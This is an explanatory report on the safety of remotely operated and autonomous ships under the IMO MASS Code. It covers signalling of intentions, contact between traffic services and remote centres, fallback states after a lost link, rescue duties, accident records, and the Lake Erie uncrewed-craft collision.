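The amendments proposed in the same survey included fixed numbers, such as a passing distance of half a nautical mile, but the researchers concluded that the regulations should not contain such numbers. Software still needs some threshold for deciding when to turn. One traffic officer in the study by Baldauf and colleagues asked whether the remote centre's threshold was one nautical mile or half a mile, as in the exercise. Publishing the figure would make the ship easier to predict, but an opportunist on another vessel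 would then know exactly how long he could hold his course before the ship turned.

Baldauf and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when people know that a ship is remotely controlled. Fourteen working traffic officers took part at a simulator centre in Warnemünde, Germany, in 2021 and 2022. In both runs, two ships met on crossing courses in a simulated German Bight. Both ships were conventionally crewed in one run, while in the other, one ship was remotely controlled from a centre supposedly in Indonesia.

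The published timings cover two operators (or two groups; the paper doesn't explain the labels). With conventional crews, both made their first call 12 minutes before the ships' closest approach. With the remotely controlled ship, one called at the same point and the other five minutes earlier. The larger difference was in how soon they became strict. Eight minutes before the closest approach, both instructed the remotely controlled ship to turn. In the conventional run, the comparable advice or instruction came four minutes before the closest approach.

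Knowing that the ship was remotely controlled also took participants' attention away from other traffic. One estimated that the ship took up about 80% of their attention, and kept wondering whether it had lost its link to shore. Another said they had called early because they trusted the ship and its operator less than an ordinary crew.

This suggests that a label can both improve and worsen behaviour, but the comparison is rough. Twelve minutes before the closest approach, the ships were 3.25 nautical miles apart in the conventional run and 5.3 in the other run, where they were therefore closing much faster. The participants may also have recognised the encounter if they had already done the conventional run. The researchers acknowledged that some of the caution would probably wear off as such ships became familiar.

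The study doesn't test whether people take advantage of a cautious ship, because traffic officers gain nothing by doing so. A suitable experiment would put navigators under time pressure in a simulator, have them meet the same ship with and without a mark, and measure when they give way.

Until somebody does that, the case is stronger for showing a ship's planned movements than for showing its mode. The kayaker needed to know that the ship had detected him and which side it would pass on, and knowing that software was steering would have helped him little.

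None of the MASS Code's 24 chapters is devoted to lights, shapes or identifying marks. IMO designed the Code to supplement its other rules, and the collision regulations prescribe lights and shapes but none that means "autonomous". Since the Code is also voluntary for now, a skipper can't assume that a ship without a special mark has an ordinary crew.

### Ways of showing what a ship will do

**Route sharing.** Ships already plan voyages as a series of waypoints. With route exchange, a ship sends this plan digitally to a traffic service, and could also send it to other vessels. The International Organization for Marine Aids to Navigation (IALA), which writes the standards for traffic services, has been preparing for this. In February 2026, China's maritime safety agency proposed a guideline on using route exchange in daily work, according to papers from IALA's traffic services committee in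 *VTS* (2026). The guideline was not among those that IALA (2026) approved in June. In September, the committee approved updated specifications for exchanging routes and for giving ships digital clearance to proceed, according to IALA's *Documents to be approved* (2026).

The tanker's officer needed the cargo ship's short-term plan, with the turn at eight minutes. A voyage plan alone would not have helped him, because it shows the ship's intended route if nothing gets in the way. The cargo ship's software has the short-term plan and could send it, but would have to send a correction whenever the plan changed. A skipper who relies on an outdated plan may be worse off than one who has none and keeps watching. If the tanker also had software that reacted to shared plans, the two ships might keep adjusting to each other.

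**Mode lights.** Everyone in sight of the ship could see a special light, even without electronics. The regulations permit additional lights only if nobody could mistake them for the prescribed ones and if they don't interfere with the look-out, which rules out most uses of red, green, white and yellow. The light would also convey very little, because a kayaker who saw throughout the encounter that software was steering would still not have known which way to paddle.

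**Public intention displays.** A ship could show its next move on its hull or mast, but text is a poor choice. A person with normal eyesight can barely read letters about 1.5 metres high from a kilometre away, so the kayaker would have needed letters more than two metres high when the ship turned towards him. An arrow or a row of moving lights would be easier to make out, but people would have to learn what the signal meant, and every company would have to use the same one.

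A display could also confirm that the ship has detected a particular boat. This would address the kayaker's main worry, but it could be dangerous if he assumed the ship would therefore avoid him. The software can detect a boat but misjudge its movement, and the ship can still hit it. The software may also have detected the boat beside his instead of his own. Before using such a signal, a company should test whether people understand it and what they do after seeing it.

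A web page or phone app could give the same information in words. It would suit the fisherman in the fjord, who had time to wonder why the ship had stopped, but not someone paddling to escape immediate danger.

Ole Andreas Alsos and colleagues at NTNU have worked on making autonomous ships more transparent to nearby vessels, including with software that can converse over VHF radio. Most working boats already have VHF, everyone on the channel hears both sides, and software could answer faster than an operator who is busy with another ship. With such software, the tanker's officer in the crossing would have heard about the turn with almost 12 minutes left.

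The software would have to interpret speech despite accents, engine noise and half-finished sentences, and identify which of several nearby ships the caller meant. People also get this wrong, and arrangements made by radio have led to collisions when an officer was talking to a different ship from the one he was looking at. It would be safer for the software to report the ship's present movement and planned turn but leave any agreement to a person. It should also identify itself as software, so that the caller doesn't think an officer has considered his request.

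VHF may move from analogue to digital voice. An IMO sub-committee established a transition scheme for this in June 2026, according to DNV's *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)* (2026). If ships and traffic services switched before small boats could afford new radios, people on those boats, who have the least information, would lose some of what they have now.

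In May 2026, IMO added the **VHF Data Exchange System (VDES)** to its rules as an alternative to AIS. VDES includes AIS itself, so existing receivers can still pick up the ship's position. Its other three components carry short messages for particular purposes, larger amounts of data over direct radio links, and larger amounts of data by satellite. Position reports and safety information have the highest priority, so a long route plan should not displace them.

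VDES equipment should also be able to check digital signatures. These matter more for intentions than for positions, because a navigator can check a reported position against radar but can't tell that an announced turn is false until the ship fails to make it.

The amendments enter into force on 1 January 2028 unless enough governments object by 1 July 2027. They let ships carry either AIS or VDES and keep the same size limits, so a company can comply by keeping its old AIS equipment, and a kayaker doesn't have to carry either system. VDES has capacity for messages about a ship's intentions, but the new equipment rule doesn't require ships to send them.

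The tanker and the kayak therefore need different remedies. A digital message giving the planned turn would serve the tanker well, and VDES could carry it. For the kayak, the best remedy may be a better manoeuvre. If the software had detected the kayak earlier and made one clear turn that avoided both vessels, the kayaker would have needed no display. Where such a turn is impossible, a horn signal he already knows is probably more useful than a new coloured light.

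### Whom a traffic service should call

A traffic service is better placed than a kayaker because it can ask questions. According to IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services*, ships generally report by radio when they enter the service's area and then keep listening on a set frequency. The service's officers may call a ship directly if there is a risk of an accident. They can give it information, advice, a warning or an instruction, but the people in charge of the ship decide how to manoeuvre.

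Anyone who needs to contact a remotely operated ship first has to work out who to speak to. On most of today's autonomous cargo ships the master is still aboard, so the traffic officer can call the bridge. If nobody is aboard, the master is ashore, and the officer has to reach the remote operations centre through the ship's radio, a telephone or a data service.

IALA's traffic-service committee began work on guidance for autonomous ships in March 2021 and completed a draft in 2024. IALA's *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024) recommends that a traffic service know at all times who commands each ship and how to reach that person. The service should also know when more than one centre may control a ship, and its display should be able to show whether a master on board or a centre has command. If the link between ship and centre fails, the service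 should still be able to receive and display information from the centre.

The draft also addresses the problem that the telephone call created for the tanker. On an ordinary VHF channel, every ship hears both sides of each conversation, so a call to one ship informs the rest. Digital messages and telephone calls remove that benefit. The draft proposes giving all ships the same message with the same intent, if necessary by sending it digitally and speaking it on the radio at the same time.

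IALA never adopted this guideline. According to IALA's *Update on additional guidance on interaction between VTS and participating ships* (2025), council members preferred one combined guideline with annexes over separate guidelines from each committee. The committee noted "with concern" that the objections were to the form and not the content. It suspended its work on autonomous ships in March 2025 until IALA could agree on an overall recommendation, but still described the need for guidance on interaction as critical.

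The traffic-service part of IALA's *Technical Documents Catalogue* (2026) lists a new guideline on digital communications, which IALA approved that June, but none on autonomous ships. A port that expects an autonomous ship therefore has to write its own procedure. The unadopted draft makes a reasonable checklist, since the dispute was over what form it should take.

The ship's first report could cover most of what a traffic officer needs: whether anyone is aboard, where the master is, which channel or telephone number reaches the master fastest, and how long an answer normally takes. The centre should report again when any of this changes. These reports would take perhaps half a minute per voyage and would spare the traffic officer from searching for a telephone number while two ships converge.

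### How an instruction reaches the ship

When a traffic officer tells a crewed ship to turn, the person who hears the instruction can usually act on it at once. With a crewless ship, the officer's voice may travel by VHF to the ship and then over the data link to the centre. The operator considers the instruction, answers by the same route and sends the ship a command.

The delay can cause confusion about what the ship has already been told. In the remotely controlled run by Baldauf and colleagues, both operators instructed the ship to turn to starboard with eight minutes left, and two minutes later instructed it to keep to its original course. One participant thought he and the centre had agreed to keep the course, but that the command to turn had probably already gone out. A centre can reduce this risk by reporting separately when it has received the instruction, when it has sent the command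 and when the ship has begun to respond. On a crewed ship, the traffic officer can usually treat these three steps as one.

Language is a further difficulty. Traffic services and foreign ships normally use English with standard phrases, and in late 2025 IALA issued a guideline on testing how well traffic officers use them. Remote operators should be as qualified as seafarers, so a navigator ashore should know the phrases too. But the local fishing fleet may not know them, and operators in another country could be unable to answer a skipper who calls in Norwegian, even if their maritime English is perfect.

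A traffic service's authority over a ship depends on the ship's location, even if its operator is in another country. Governments may make participation in a traffic service mandatory only within their territorial waters, as Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency explains in *MGN 401 (M+F) Amendment 3 Navigation*. Further out, a service may offer information and advice to ships that choose to take part, or may operate alongside international routeing and reporting schemes. An operator in Indonesia whose ship is in German waters therefore has to heed a German traffic officer just as a master on the bridge would. But if she ignores the officer, the authorities can't question her by boarding the ship.

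### Where the pilot should be

Pilots are local experts who guide ships through difficult waters. A pilot usually comes alongside in a launch, climbs a rope ladder, agrees a plan with the master and tells the helmsman how to steer. An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to rig the ladder or pull a pilot out of the water after a fall, and it may not have a bridge with usable controls.

A pilot who boards has the best view of the harbour but may have to give orders to an operator ashore, with a delay that matters most near a quay. Giving the pilot the controls would avoid the delay, but the company would then have to train pilots on its equipment, and everyone would need to know that control had moved from the centre to the ship. If the rule that a master should accompany anyone on board covers pilots, the company would also have to send a master. Before the ship arrives, the port should settle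 with the flag State whether the rule covers pilots.

The pilot could instead sit beside the operator in the centre. They could talk without delay and look at the same screens, but the pilot would lose the feel of the ship and the view from the bridge. This works only if the centre is close enough to reach, and a pilot in Germany can't easily join an operator in Indonesia.

The remaining option is for the pilot to work from a station in the port and advise the centre by radio or telephone. German pilots already advise ships from shore radar stations when visibility is poor, but they are normally advising an officer who can look out of the window. If the pilot and the operator are both ashore, they may be relying on the same radar data, and both may miss a small vessel such as a kayak.

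Whichever arrangement a port chooses, the pilot and master should begin by exchanging information, as they do on any ship. The master normally explains how the ship handles and reports any defects. For an autonomous ship, the master should also explain how long commands take to reach it, who can override the software and what the ship will do if it enters a fallback state. The pilot can then warn the tug crews and the people handling the lines on the quay, who would otherwise not know why the ship had stopped.

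## Handling a lost link, a fire or a person in distress

A tug crew that sees an autonomous ship stop cannot tell whether the ship has broken down or is following a plan. Both may well be true, because under IMO's MASS Code the company plans before the voyage how the ship will respond to failures, and the ship should be able to carry out that plan without help from shore.

### From a fault to a contingency plan

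Suppose a crewless ship has two links to its remote operations centre, one by mobile network and one by satellite, and the satellite terminal fails. The ship can still sail within its operational envelope, so under the Code it is in a "degraded state". The operator should get an alert that the ship has lost its backup link, and the voyage continues.

If the mobile link then fails as well, nobody ashore can supervise the ship. Unless its envelope allows unsupervised sailing, the ship should enter a fallback state. The company must define in advance how the ship enters that state, stays in it safely and recovers from it, and all of this must be testable. According to the IMO, the machinery should also support the fallback state when the connection is lost. If the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should have several independent fallback states available at the same time, and its record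 should show the order in which it tries them.

A contingency plan takes over when a fallback state is not enough. For example, if a thruster fails while the ship is holding position, the wind may push it towards rocks. The plan might then be to drop anchor and call a tug. The Code provides for remote or automatic anchoring in such cases. It also provides for emergency towing gear that works without a crew if there is no other quick way to deploy it.

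A ship is in an "unsafe state" when it has left its envelope but has not reached a fallback state. The software should raise an alert if the ship can't reach a fallback state.

The same fault can have different results at different times. A broken thermal camera might leave a ship in a degraded state on a clear afternoon but force it into a fallback state after dark.

### How each fallback action endangers others

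The Code leaves the choice of fallback actions to the company. The obvious choices all cause trouble somewhere.

| Action | Open sea | Narrow channel | Ferry crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Little danger at first, but the ship may drift into a traffic lane | The ship may run aground or drift across the channel | The ferry has to avoid a ship that is moving sideways |
| Hold position with thrusters | Fairly safe while power and position data last | The ship blocks the traffic behind it | The ferry captain may think the ship is giving way |
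| Anchor | Often impossible because the water is too deep | The ship may swing across the channel, or the anchor may damage a cable | The ship may block the route for hours |
| Continue slowly | Often the least disruptive choice | The channel stays open, but wind and current have more effect on steering | The ferry meets a moving ship that nobody is supervising |
| Return | The turn surprises anyone who doesn't know the plan | The ship turns across the channel and meets the traffic behind it | The ship may cross the ferry's route a second time |

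Even stopping takes space. International manoeuvring standards allow a ship up to 15 times its own length for an emergency stop, which is 1,350 metres for a 90-metre ship. A stopped ship drifting at one knot reaches a channel edge 100 metres away in a little over three minutes. If the 90-metre ship anchors in 20 metres of water with 100 metres of chain, its stern could sweep a circle nearly 380 metres wide.

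A company therefore needs different fallback actions for different parts of the route, and the form for the ship's record allows for this. The Code also calls for the company to assess the risks of each fallback state and show that it does not increase the threat to other ships. If the fallback is to stop on a ferry route, the company could hardly show this without talking to the ferry operator.

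### Who learns of a failure

Under paragraph 8.4.5 of the Code, a ship should be "capable of notifying its onboard crew and remote operators" when it enters a fallback state and while it remains in one. The paragraph does not mention other ships or traffic services. If the link has failed and nobody is aboard, the notice may reach no one, because it would have to travel over the broken link. The operator's console shows that the connection is down, but she has to infer from the fallback table what the ship is probably doing.

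Under the collision regulations, a vessel is "not under command" if exceptional circumstances leave it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require. It signals this to everyone in sight with two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls by day. Almost all other vessels must then keep out of its way. If a crewless ship loses its link, only its own systems can switch on the lights or hoist the balls.

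A ship without engine power clearly qualifies for this signal, but one that has lost its link and can still steer round other vessels probably doesn't. Showing the signal would wrongly suggest that the ship couldn't move out of the way. In clear weather, it therefore looks like any other ship that has stopped. In fog, other vessels get slightly more information, because a power-driven vessel that has stopped without anchoring must sound two long blasts at least every two minutes.

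Under Chapter 18 of the Code, the centre should have reliable communication with third parties, and its operators should be able to send them sufficient, timely and accurate information. But the chapter doesn't specify which events call for a message or how soon the operator should send it, so a centre with excellent communication equipment could still leave a traffic service to discover a failure on radar.

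Traffic services have little guidance for such a call. An early draft of IALA's guideline on autonomous ships proposed automated alerts, tools for assessing risk in real time, and training in coordinating emergencies with remote centres. In the December 2024 version, IALA reduced this to one sentence advising traffic services to consider whether their emergency procedures reflect the mix of ships.

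The main gap is that no clear rule requires anyone to tell nearby boats when an ordinary fault makes a ship stop, slow or turn back while it can still manoeuvre. In a traffic-service area, local reporting rules may at least mean that the traffic officer is told. A fisherman in a fjord without such a service can only judge what is happening from the ship's movements.

The ship could close much of this gap itself. IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), whose sponsors included Spain and the United Arab Emirates, contains draft wording that calls for the ship to store the time of every fallback response automatically, on board and at the centre. A system that can log a fallback response could also broadcast it. AIS can already carry short safety texts, and VHF radio could carry a recorded voice message, both without relying on the link to shore.

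If a ship broadcast every brief fault, skippers would learn to ignore the messages, and a message that nobody was supervising the ship might attract thieves. A company could avoid most of these problems by broadcasting only when a fallback changes the ship's movement near other vessels, and by describing the movement without giving the cause, as in "Stopping and holding position", which would have been enough for the fisherman.

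When IMO drafts the binding code, it could add a duty to notify others. Some delegations wanted to leave substantial new matters to the experience-building phase that comes before the binding code, according to IMO's report of the session that adopted the current Code.

### A lost link in a busy approach

In a hypothetical case, a 90-metre cargo ship with nobody aboard enters port through a marked channel at 8 knots. A small coaster follows 800 metres behind at the same speed. If the cargo ship loses its link, its software waits one minute for it to return, then slows the ship to 4 knots. Four minutes later, the ship stops and holds position.

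The table treats changes of speed as immediate. Real ships take longer to slow down, which would give the coaster a little more room.

| Minute | Cargo ship | Remote operator | Traffic service | Coaster's skipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | The satellite link fails, and the mobile link carries on | An alert shows that the backup has gone | No sign of a problem | No sign of a problem |
| 0 | The mobile link fails | The picture freezes, and the console shows no connection | A ship on a normal track at 8 knots | A ship 800 metres ahead at the same speed |
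| 1 | Slows to 4 knots | She knows the ship should be slowing but can't confirm it, and telephones the traffic service | The ship's speed drops for no known reason | The gap begins to shrink |
| 3 | Continues at 4 knots | She gets through and explains that the ship should stop in two minutes | The traffic officer learns the reason | The gap is about 550 metres; he calls the ship by radio and nobody answers |
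| 4 | Continues at 4 knots | She learns from the traffic officer that the ship did slow down | The officer warns all vessels by radio | The gap is about 430 metres; he hears the warning and slows to 4 knots |
| 5 | Stops and holds position | She relies on the officer's radar for the ship's position | The radar shows that the ship has stopped | He has about three and a half minutes to stop or find a way round |
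| 12 | The link returns | She checks the water around the ship and tells the officer when it will move | The officer passes this on by radio | He knows when to expect the ship to move |

Losing the data link cuts off the skipper's radio call as well as the operator's screen, because the ship relays VHF calls over that link. Calls to the ship therefore go unanswered just when other people have most reason to make them, unless the ship's software can answer or the centre has access to a radio transmitter on shore.

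For several minutes, the operator knows less about the ship's actual movements than the traffic officer does. The operator knows the plan, the officer can see the track on radar, and the skipper can see the ship itself. None of them has all of this information until they talk to one another.

If the operator had not telephoned and the skipper had kept his speed, his boat would have been about 300 metres from the cargo ship when it stopped and would have reached it about 75 seconds later. He would probably have noticed and turned, but in a narrow channel he might have had little room.

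In this example the telephone call takes two minutes, which is optimistic if a network fault has cut off several of the operator's ships at once. The centre's computer could automatically message the traffic service as soon as the link drops. The company could also give the service the ship's fallback plan before the ship arrives, so the officer would recognise the sudden drop to 4 knots.

The Code calls for onboard crew and remote operators to hold joint drills for emergencies and system failures, but it does not mention traffic services or other vessels in these drills. Published results of lost-link drills that include them are hard to find, so there is little evidence of how long the calls take in practice. A port could find out cheaply by having a company deliberately cut the link during a quiet hour, with a pilot boat following the ship, and comparing when each person learned what had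 happened.

### Fires and security incidents

A fire in a single compartment should not make the ship lose control. It may put the ship into a fallback state only if the compartment is directly connected to the ship's control, as a room of navigation computers would be.

The operator first needs to know that the fire is real. Under the Code, detection and confirmation should be independent, so she might use a camera to confirm a smoke detector's alarm. She then locates the fire, chooses an extinguishing system, and monitors smoke and the temperature in neighbouring spaces to see whether the fire is spreading. She also monitors the ship's stability, because water from the fire pumps can collect on one side and make the ship lean. If nobody acknowledges the first alarm, a second should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship.

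Many engine rooms have a system that floods the space with carbon dioxide to put out a fire. The gas can kill anyone inside, so a crew has to account for everyone before releasing it. An operator who is certain that nobody is aboard can release it at once. But the same system could kill firefighters who board later, so the Code provides for warnings on board before and during a release, and for a way to isolate the system before people enter a compartment.

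The Code provides more for outside firefighters than for most other outsiders. Under 20.2.8, the company should have procedures for sending them relevant information during and after a fire, and the firefighters should be able to communicate with both the ship and the centre. They would want to know what is burning, what cargo is next to it, whether gas has been released and whether machinery could start by remote control while they are aboard. A fire can burn through the cables that carry some of this information, so it makes sense to keep the cargo list and deck plans ashore too. This provision does not cover people on a yacht downwind of the smoke, who would depend on the firefighters or the coastguard to warn them.

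In a security incident, the centre may have to cut the link deliberately. If an intruder gets into the centre's systems, a separate mechanism should isolate those systems and shut down communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or another secure location takes over. The original centre should reconnect only after somebody has checked that it is secure. Until then, traffic officers need a way to verify callers, such as a number agreed in advance, because the intruder could phone them and pretend to be the operator.

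The Code provides for information to keep responders and other ships safe after a security incident (12.6). This covers a coaster behind a ship that a hacker has stopped in the channel, but the Code has no equivalent provision for when a broken sensor stops the ship in the same place, although the coaster is in the same danger.

### Rescue by a ship with nobody aboard

A ship's master must also respond to other people's emergencies. Under Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), governments must require the masters of their ships to assist anyone found at sea in danger of being lost, and to go as fast as possible to people in distress when this can reasonably be expected. Neither duty applies if it would seriously endanger the master's own ship, crew or passengers.

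Legal scholars disagree about how much help a crewless ship can reasonably be expected to give people in distress. Some argue for a lower standard, since nobody is aboard to pull people from the water or look after them. In *(No) Help in Sight?*, a legal analysis from the German Aerospace Center, Halog rejects this and argues that a duty to rescue includes a duty to prepare, because otherwise an owner could avoid the duty to rescue by leaving out the equipment. Even without a medic, a crewless ship can have a means of climbing aboard and a space with food, water and medical supplies, though Halog considers cost the real obstacle to providing them.

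This is convincing for a large cargo ship, where a simple shelter would take up little of the space and budget, but less so for a small survey vessel with hardly any room inside. Even a small vessel could stay with the survivors, light up the water and report their position.

IMO also considered whether such limited help would be enough. The IMRF, an international federation of rescue organisations, objected in 2024 that rescuers normally ask the nearest ship to help, and that there are few dedicated rescue vessels or aircraft far from land. If fewer passing ships can pick people up, survivors there will wait longer. In June 2025, IMO's safety committee decided that crewless ships should be able to help people in distress and have a plan for doing so, according to MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025).

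The adopted Code calls for a plan specific to each ship, covering the ship and its centre. Any rescue equipment on board should be safe to use without a crew. Survivors should have information, a way to talk to the centre, and safe accommodation until they reach a place of safety. In the draft that Halog examined, the provisions on equipment and accommodation were "expected performances", which are ways of meeting a requirement, but in the final text they are requirements. A flag State can still agree to waive whole chapters in this part of the Code, depending on the ship's functions and concept of operations. A waiver would not remove the duty under UNCLOS.

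The Code does not settle whether the equipment has to work for someone who can't help themselves. People in cold water can lose the use of their hands within about ten minutes, so a ladder that a fit volunteer climbs easily may be useless to an exhausted swimmer. According to IMRF's *Exploring the future of MASS at the Third JAMS London International Seminar*, Roly McKie argued at the seminar that autonomous ships must be able to recover people from the water and not merely offer other "assistance".

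The ship can also endanger the people it is rescuing. Its propellers and thrusters must not run close to people in the water, but if the ship loses its link during a rescue, it may enter a fallback state that uses thrusters to hold position. The rescue plan therefore needs its own fallback, such as drifting with the thrusters off.

Taking survivors aboard a crewless ship also conflicts with the rule that a master should accompany anyone on board, because the master is ashore and the rule makes no exception for survivors. The seafarers' union Nautilus had argued strongly for that rule, according to *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee* (Appleton, 2025). The rule was presumably not meant to prevent rescues, so the flag State and the company should agree on an exception in the rescue plan, including who will look after the survivors by radio and how soon somebody qualified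 can reach them.

The master ashore must also be able to make the ship carry out the rescue, as UiT's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* points out. Appointing a master does not satisfy the law if the ship and centre lack the means to help. Shipping Australia (2025) questions whether the technology is mature enough and whether ships, remote centres and rescue coordinators can work together well. Christian Spain told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the duty to provide people, equipment or shelter "cannot be shirked because it is inconvenient".

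None of these sources reports a drill in which a crewless cargo ship recovered people from the sea. A useful drill would test the ship in waves, with a rescue coordinator directing it through its remote centre. It would use weighted dummies as well as volunteers, to check whether the ship can recover people who can't climb a ladder.

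## Preserving records and investigating accidents

After a collision between ordinary ships, investigators can go aboard, copy the recorders and interview the people who were on the bridge. If one of the ships is remotely operated, much of the evidence is in a centre that may be in another country. The pictures on the operator's screens are lost within seconds unless a computer saves them. If the ship sinks, the centre's files may be the only record of what the ship's software did.

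### The records an investigator needs

Large ships carry a voyage data recorder, which stores the ship's position, speed, heading, radar picture, main alarms, rudder and engine orders, and sound from the bridge and the VHF radio. Investigators can use it to see how the ship moved, but not what a person ashore knew.

Suppose the fisherman in the fjord was injured when the stopped ship moved off. An investigator would need at least these records:

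| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Voyage data recorder | When the ship stopped, when it moved off and how fast |
| Sensor files | Whether any camera or radar picked up the marker buoy |
| Software version and decisions | Whether the software rejected the buoy as a wave, and why it treated the ship as ready to continue |
| Link quality | How late the picture reached the centre, and how much detail it had lost |
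| Console displays | Whether the buoy was on a screen, and how large |
| Operator inputs | Which ship she was dealing with, what she clicked and when |
| Voice recordings from the centre | Whether a colleague warned or distracted her, and what she told the traffic service |

The investigator needs both the ship's original video, which shows what was visible to the camera, and the compressed copy, which shows what the operator could have seen. If a buoy is visible only in the original, the operator could not have spotted it on her screen. Storing both versions is practical. A compressed stream of 4 megabits a second takes up about 1.3 terabytes in 30 days, and an original at ten times that rate would still fit on one large hard disk.

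The software's log should include the objects it rejected, because otherwise it won't show a buoy that the software misclassified as a wave. The company should also keep an exact copy of the software that was running, even if it installs an update the next night. Investigators need that copy to replay the sensor files and change one thing at a time, such as the sharpness of the camera image, to see whether the ship would still have moved off.

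Part of the explanation may be in another ship's records. If the operator missed the buoy because of an engine alarm on a second ship, the investigator also needs that ship's alert records. The second ship may have a different owner and flag State.

Microphones on a ship's bridge don't pick up what people say ashore, so a centre needs its own, and it should also record its telephone lines. A lack of such recordings has limited an investigation involving a crewed ship. After a fatal collision involving a US Coast Guard cutter, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, recommended recorders for the whole cutter fleet. Professional Mariner's *NTSB: Fatal cutter collision due to lack of proper lookout* reports that vessel data and bridge audio would have given investigators more information.

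### Matching clocks in two places

To combine these records, the investigator has to know how far apart the clocks were. Ships usually take the time from satellites, while a centre's computers usually get it over a network. If one clock is three seconds out, an operator who reacted to an alarm can seem to have acted before it.

Messages between the ship and the centre can reveal the error. Suppose the centre sends a command at 14:02:10.0 by its own clock. The ship logs the command at 14:02:13.4 and replies at 14:02:13.5, both by the ship's clock. The reply reaches the centre at 14:02:11.1, which is apparently 2.4 seconds before the ship sent it. If messages take equally long in both directions, the ship's clock is ahead by the average of the two differences:

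((13.4 − 10.0) + (13.5 − 11.1)) ÷ 2 = 2.9 seconds

The whole exchange took 1.1 seconds by the centre's clock. The ship spent 0.1 seconds of that preparing its reply, so the messages were in transit for 1.0 second in total. Even if one direction was much slower than the other, the estimated difference between the two clocks can be wrong by half a second at most. Computers routinely set their clocks over a network this way. A ship and its centre should store a new measurement every few minutes, because clocks drift and the link may fail just before an accident.

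Each video frame needs two timestamps, one for when the camera took it and one for when the screen showed it. An outside source, such as a traffic service's radar recording or a witness's phone video, is also useful because false satellite signals can shift a ship's clock along with its position.

### Storage under the MASS Code

Under IMO's MASS Code (9.10), the company should store data for a period it sets in advance, which must be at least 30 days. The logs should be detailed enough to "restore a complete record" of the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decisions where the ship uses them. There should be ways to protect onboard data during an incident and retrieve it afterwards.

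The rules on voyage data recorders should apply to every MASS. Ordinary cargo ships need a recorder only if they are 3,000 gross tonnage or more, so this seems to extend the requirement to much smaller ships, although a company could argue that the size limit in those rules still applies.

An investigator could use the word "complete" to ask for everything in the table above, but the logging paragraphs do not mention console displays or voices in the centre. A company might believe that a list of alerts and commands is complete, and find out after an accident that the investigator disagrees. It would do better to settle the list with the flag State during approval.

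A centre's records are unlikely to be lost at sea, but people whose conduct is in question may have access to the server. The centre therefore needs to guard the records against tampering. One common method gives each log entry a digital fingerprint, a short code that the computer calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If anyone alters an entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Somebody with full control of the server could still recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as the flag State's authority.

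Thirty days is long enough after a serious collision, which the authorities normally hear about the same day, but it is short for a fisherman who has lost his gear. He may spend two weeks finding out which company runs the ship and another three waiting for a reply, by which time the centre may have deleted the files. He should write to the company and the flag State at once, giving the time and position and asking them to keep the data. He has no right under the Code to have it kept, but a company that deleted the files after such a letter would have trouble explaining this to a court.

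### Who can ask for the records

Under paragraph 9.10.5 of the Code, logged data should be available on request to the flag State's authority and to "other marine investigation authorities". These presumably include investigators from the country where the accident happened. If a ship operated from a centre in Indonesia hit another vessel in German waters, German investigators could cite the Code when asking for the centre's files. But the Code is voluntary, so they might still depend on cooperation from Indonesia or the flag State.

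The paragraph does not name the owner of the other vessel, anyone who was injured, the port's users or the public. The company may choose to share data with them. IMO's guidelines on recorders, which the Code cites, treat the shipowner as the owner of the recorded information and give it an early copy even during an investigation. The company can therefore study a recording of the last ten minutes before a collision, while an injured person has only his memory and perhaps a track on his phone.

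Someone harmed in an accident can try to get the records through a court. In English and American lawsuits, each side normally has to disclose relevant documents, including electronic ones, but courts in many other countries order much less disclosure. Going to court is also slow and expensive, so it may be realistic for the owner of a damaged tanker but hardly for a fisherman who lost a few thousand euros' worth of nets. If he appears in the ship's video, a data-protection request may be cheaper.

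He could also wait for an official investigation, but investigators can't take on every case, and lost nets would rarely qualify. When they do investigate, outsiders can learn a lot. According to the NTSB's *Safer Seas Digest*, the agency posts its full reports online, along with the docket of evidence behind each one.

These reports take a long time. In October 2023, the crewed cargo ships *Polesie* and *Verity* collided in the German Bight and five people died. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch published its *Report on the investigation of the collision* in February 2026, 28 months later. In Britain and many other countries, the owner of a damaged vessel normally has only two years to sue over a collision, and so may have to start a case before the official report is published.

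An injured person may not be able to use an official investigator's explanation of the accident in court. Under British rules, a Marine Accident Investigation Branch report is inadmissible in proceedings about liability unless the Chief Inspector or a court decides otherwise. American law similarly keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions, though not its factual evidence, out of damages claims. There is a good reason for these rules, since an operator who knows that her interview could help somebody sue her employer is less likely to admit that she was looking at another ship. But the injured person then has to prove the same facts again from records held mostly by the company.

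### The Lake Erie collision

The best-documented public case involves a SeaTrac SP-48, a surfboard-shaped research craft less than five metres long. It belonged to NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, which was using it to collect water samples. On the evening of 10 August 2024, it was working on Lake Erie off Monroe, Michigan.

The uncrewed craft's remote pilot was working from home, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). The craft's navigation cameras and video recording were off. It was in a mode that kept it near fixed waypoints and returned it if it drifted beyond a radius of 150 feet (46 metres). At about 19:12, a 45-foot motor boat ran over it at about 20 knots. The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck, leaving him with minor injuries, and the wrecked craft jammed in one of the boat's propellers.

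The boater never saw the craft he hit. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, in waves three feet high, and it could not sound a warning. He had 60 years of experience but was not using AIS, radar or a chart plotter, and the rules did not require him to. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, adds that the radar mast was folded down and that he was not listening to the VHF radio. AIS would have shown him the craft, but radar probably would not, because fibreglass reflects radar poorly.

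The NTSB concluded that the boater could not easily have noticed the craft and so could not have avoided it. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the agency also found the pilot's monitoring passive and inadequate for an area where leisure boats are common. The craft could not assess the traffic or take avoiding action by itself, and nobody was keeping a proper look-out.

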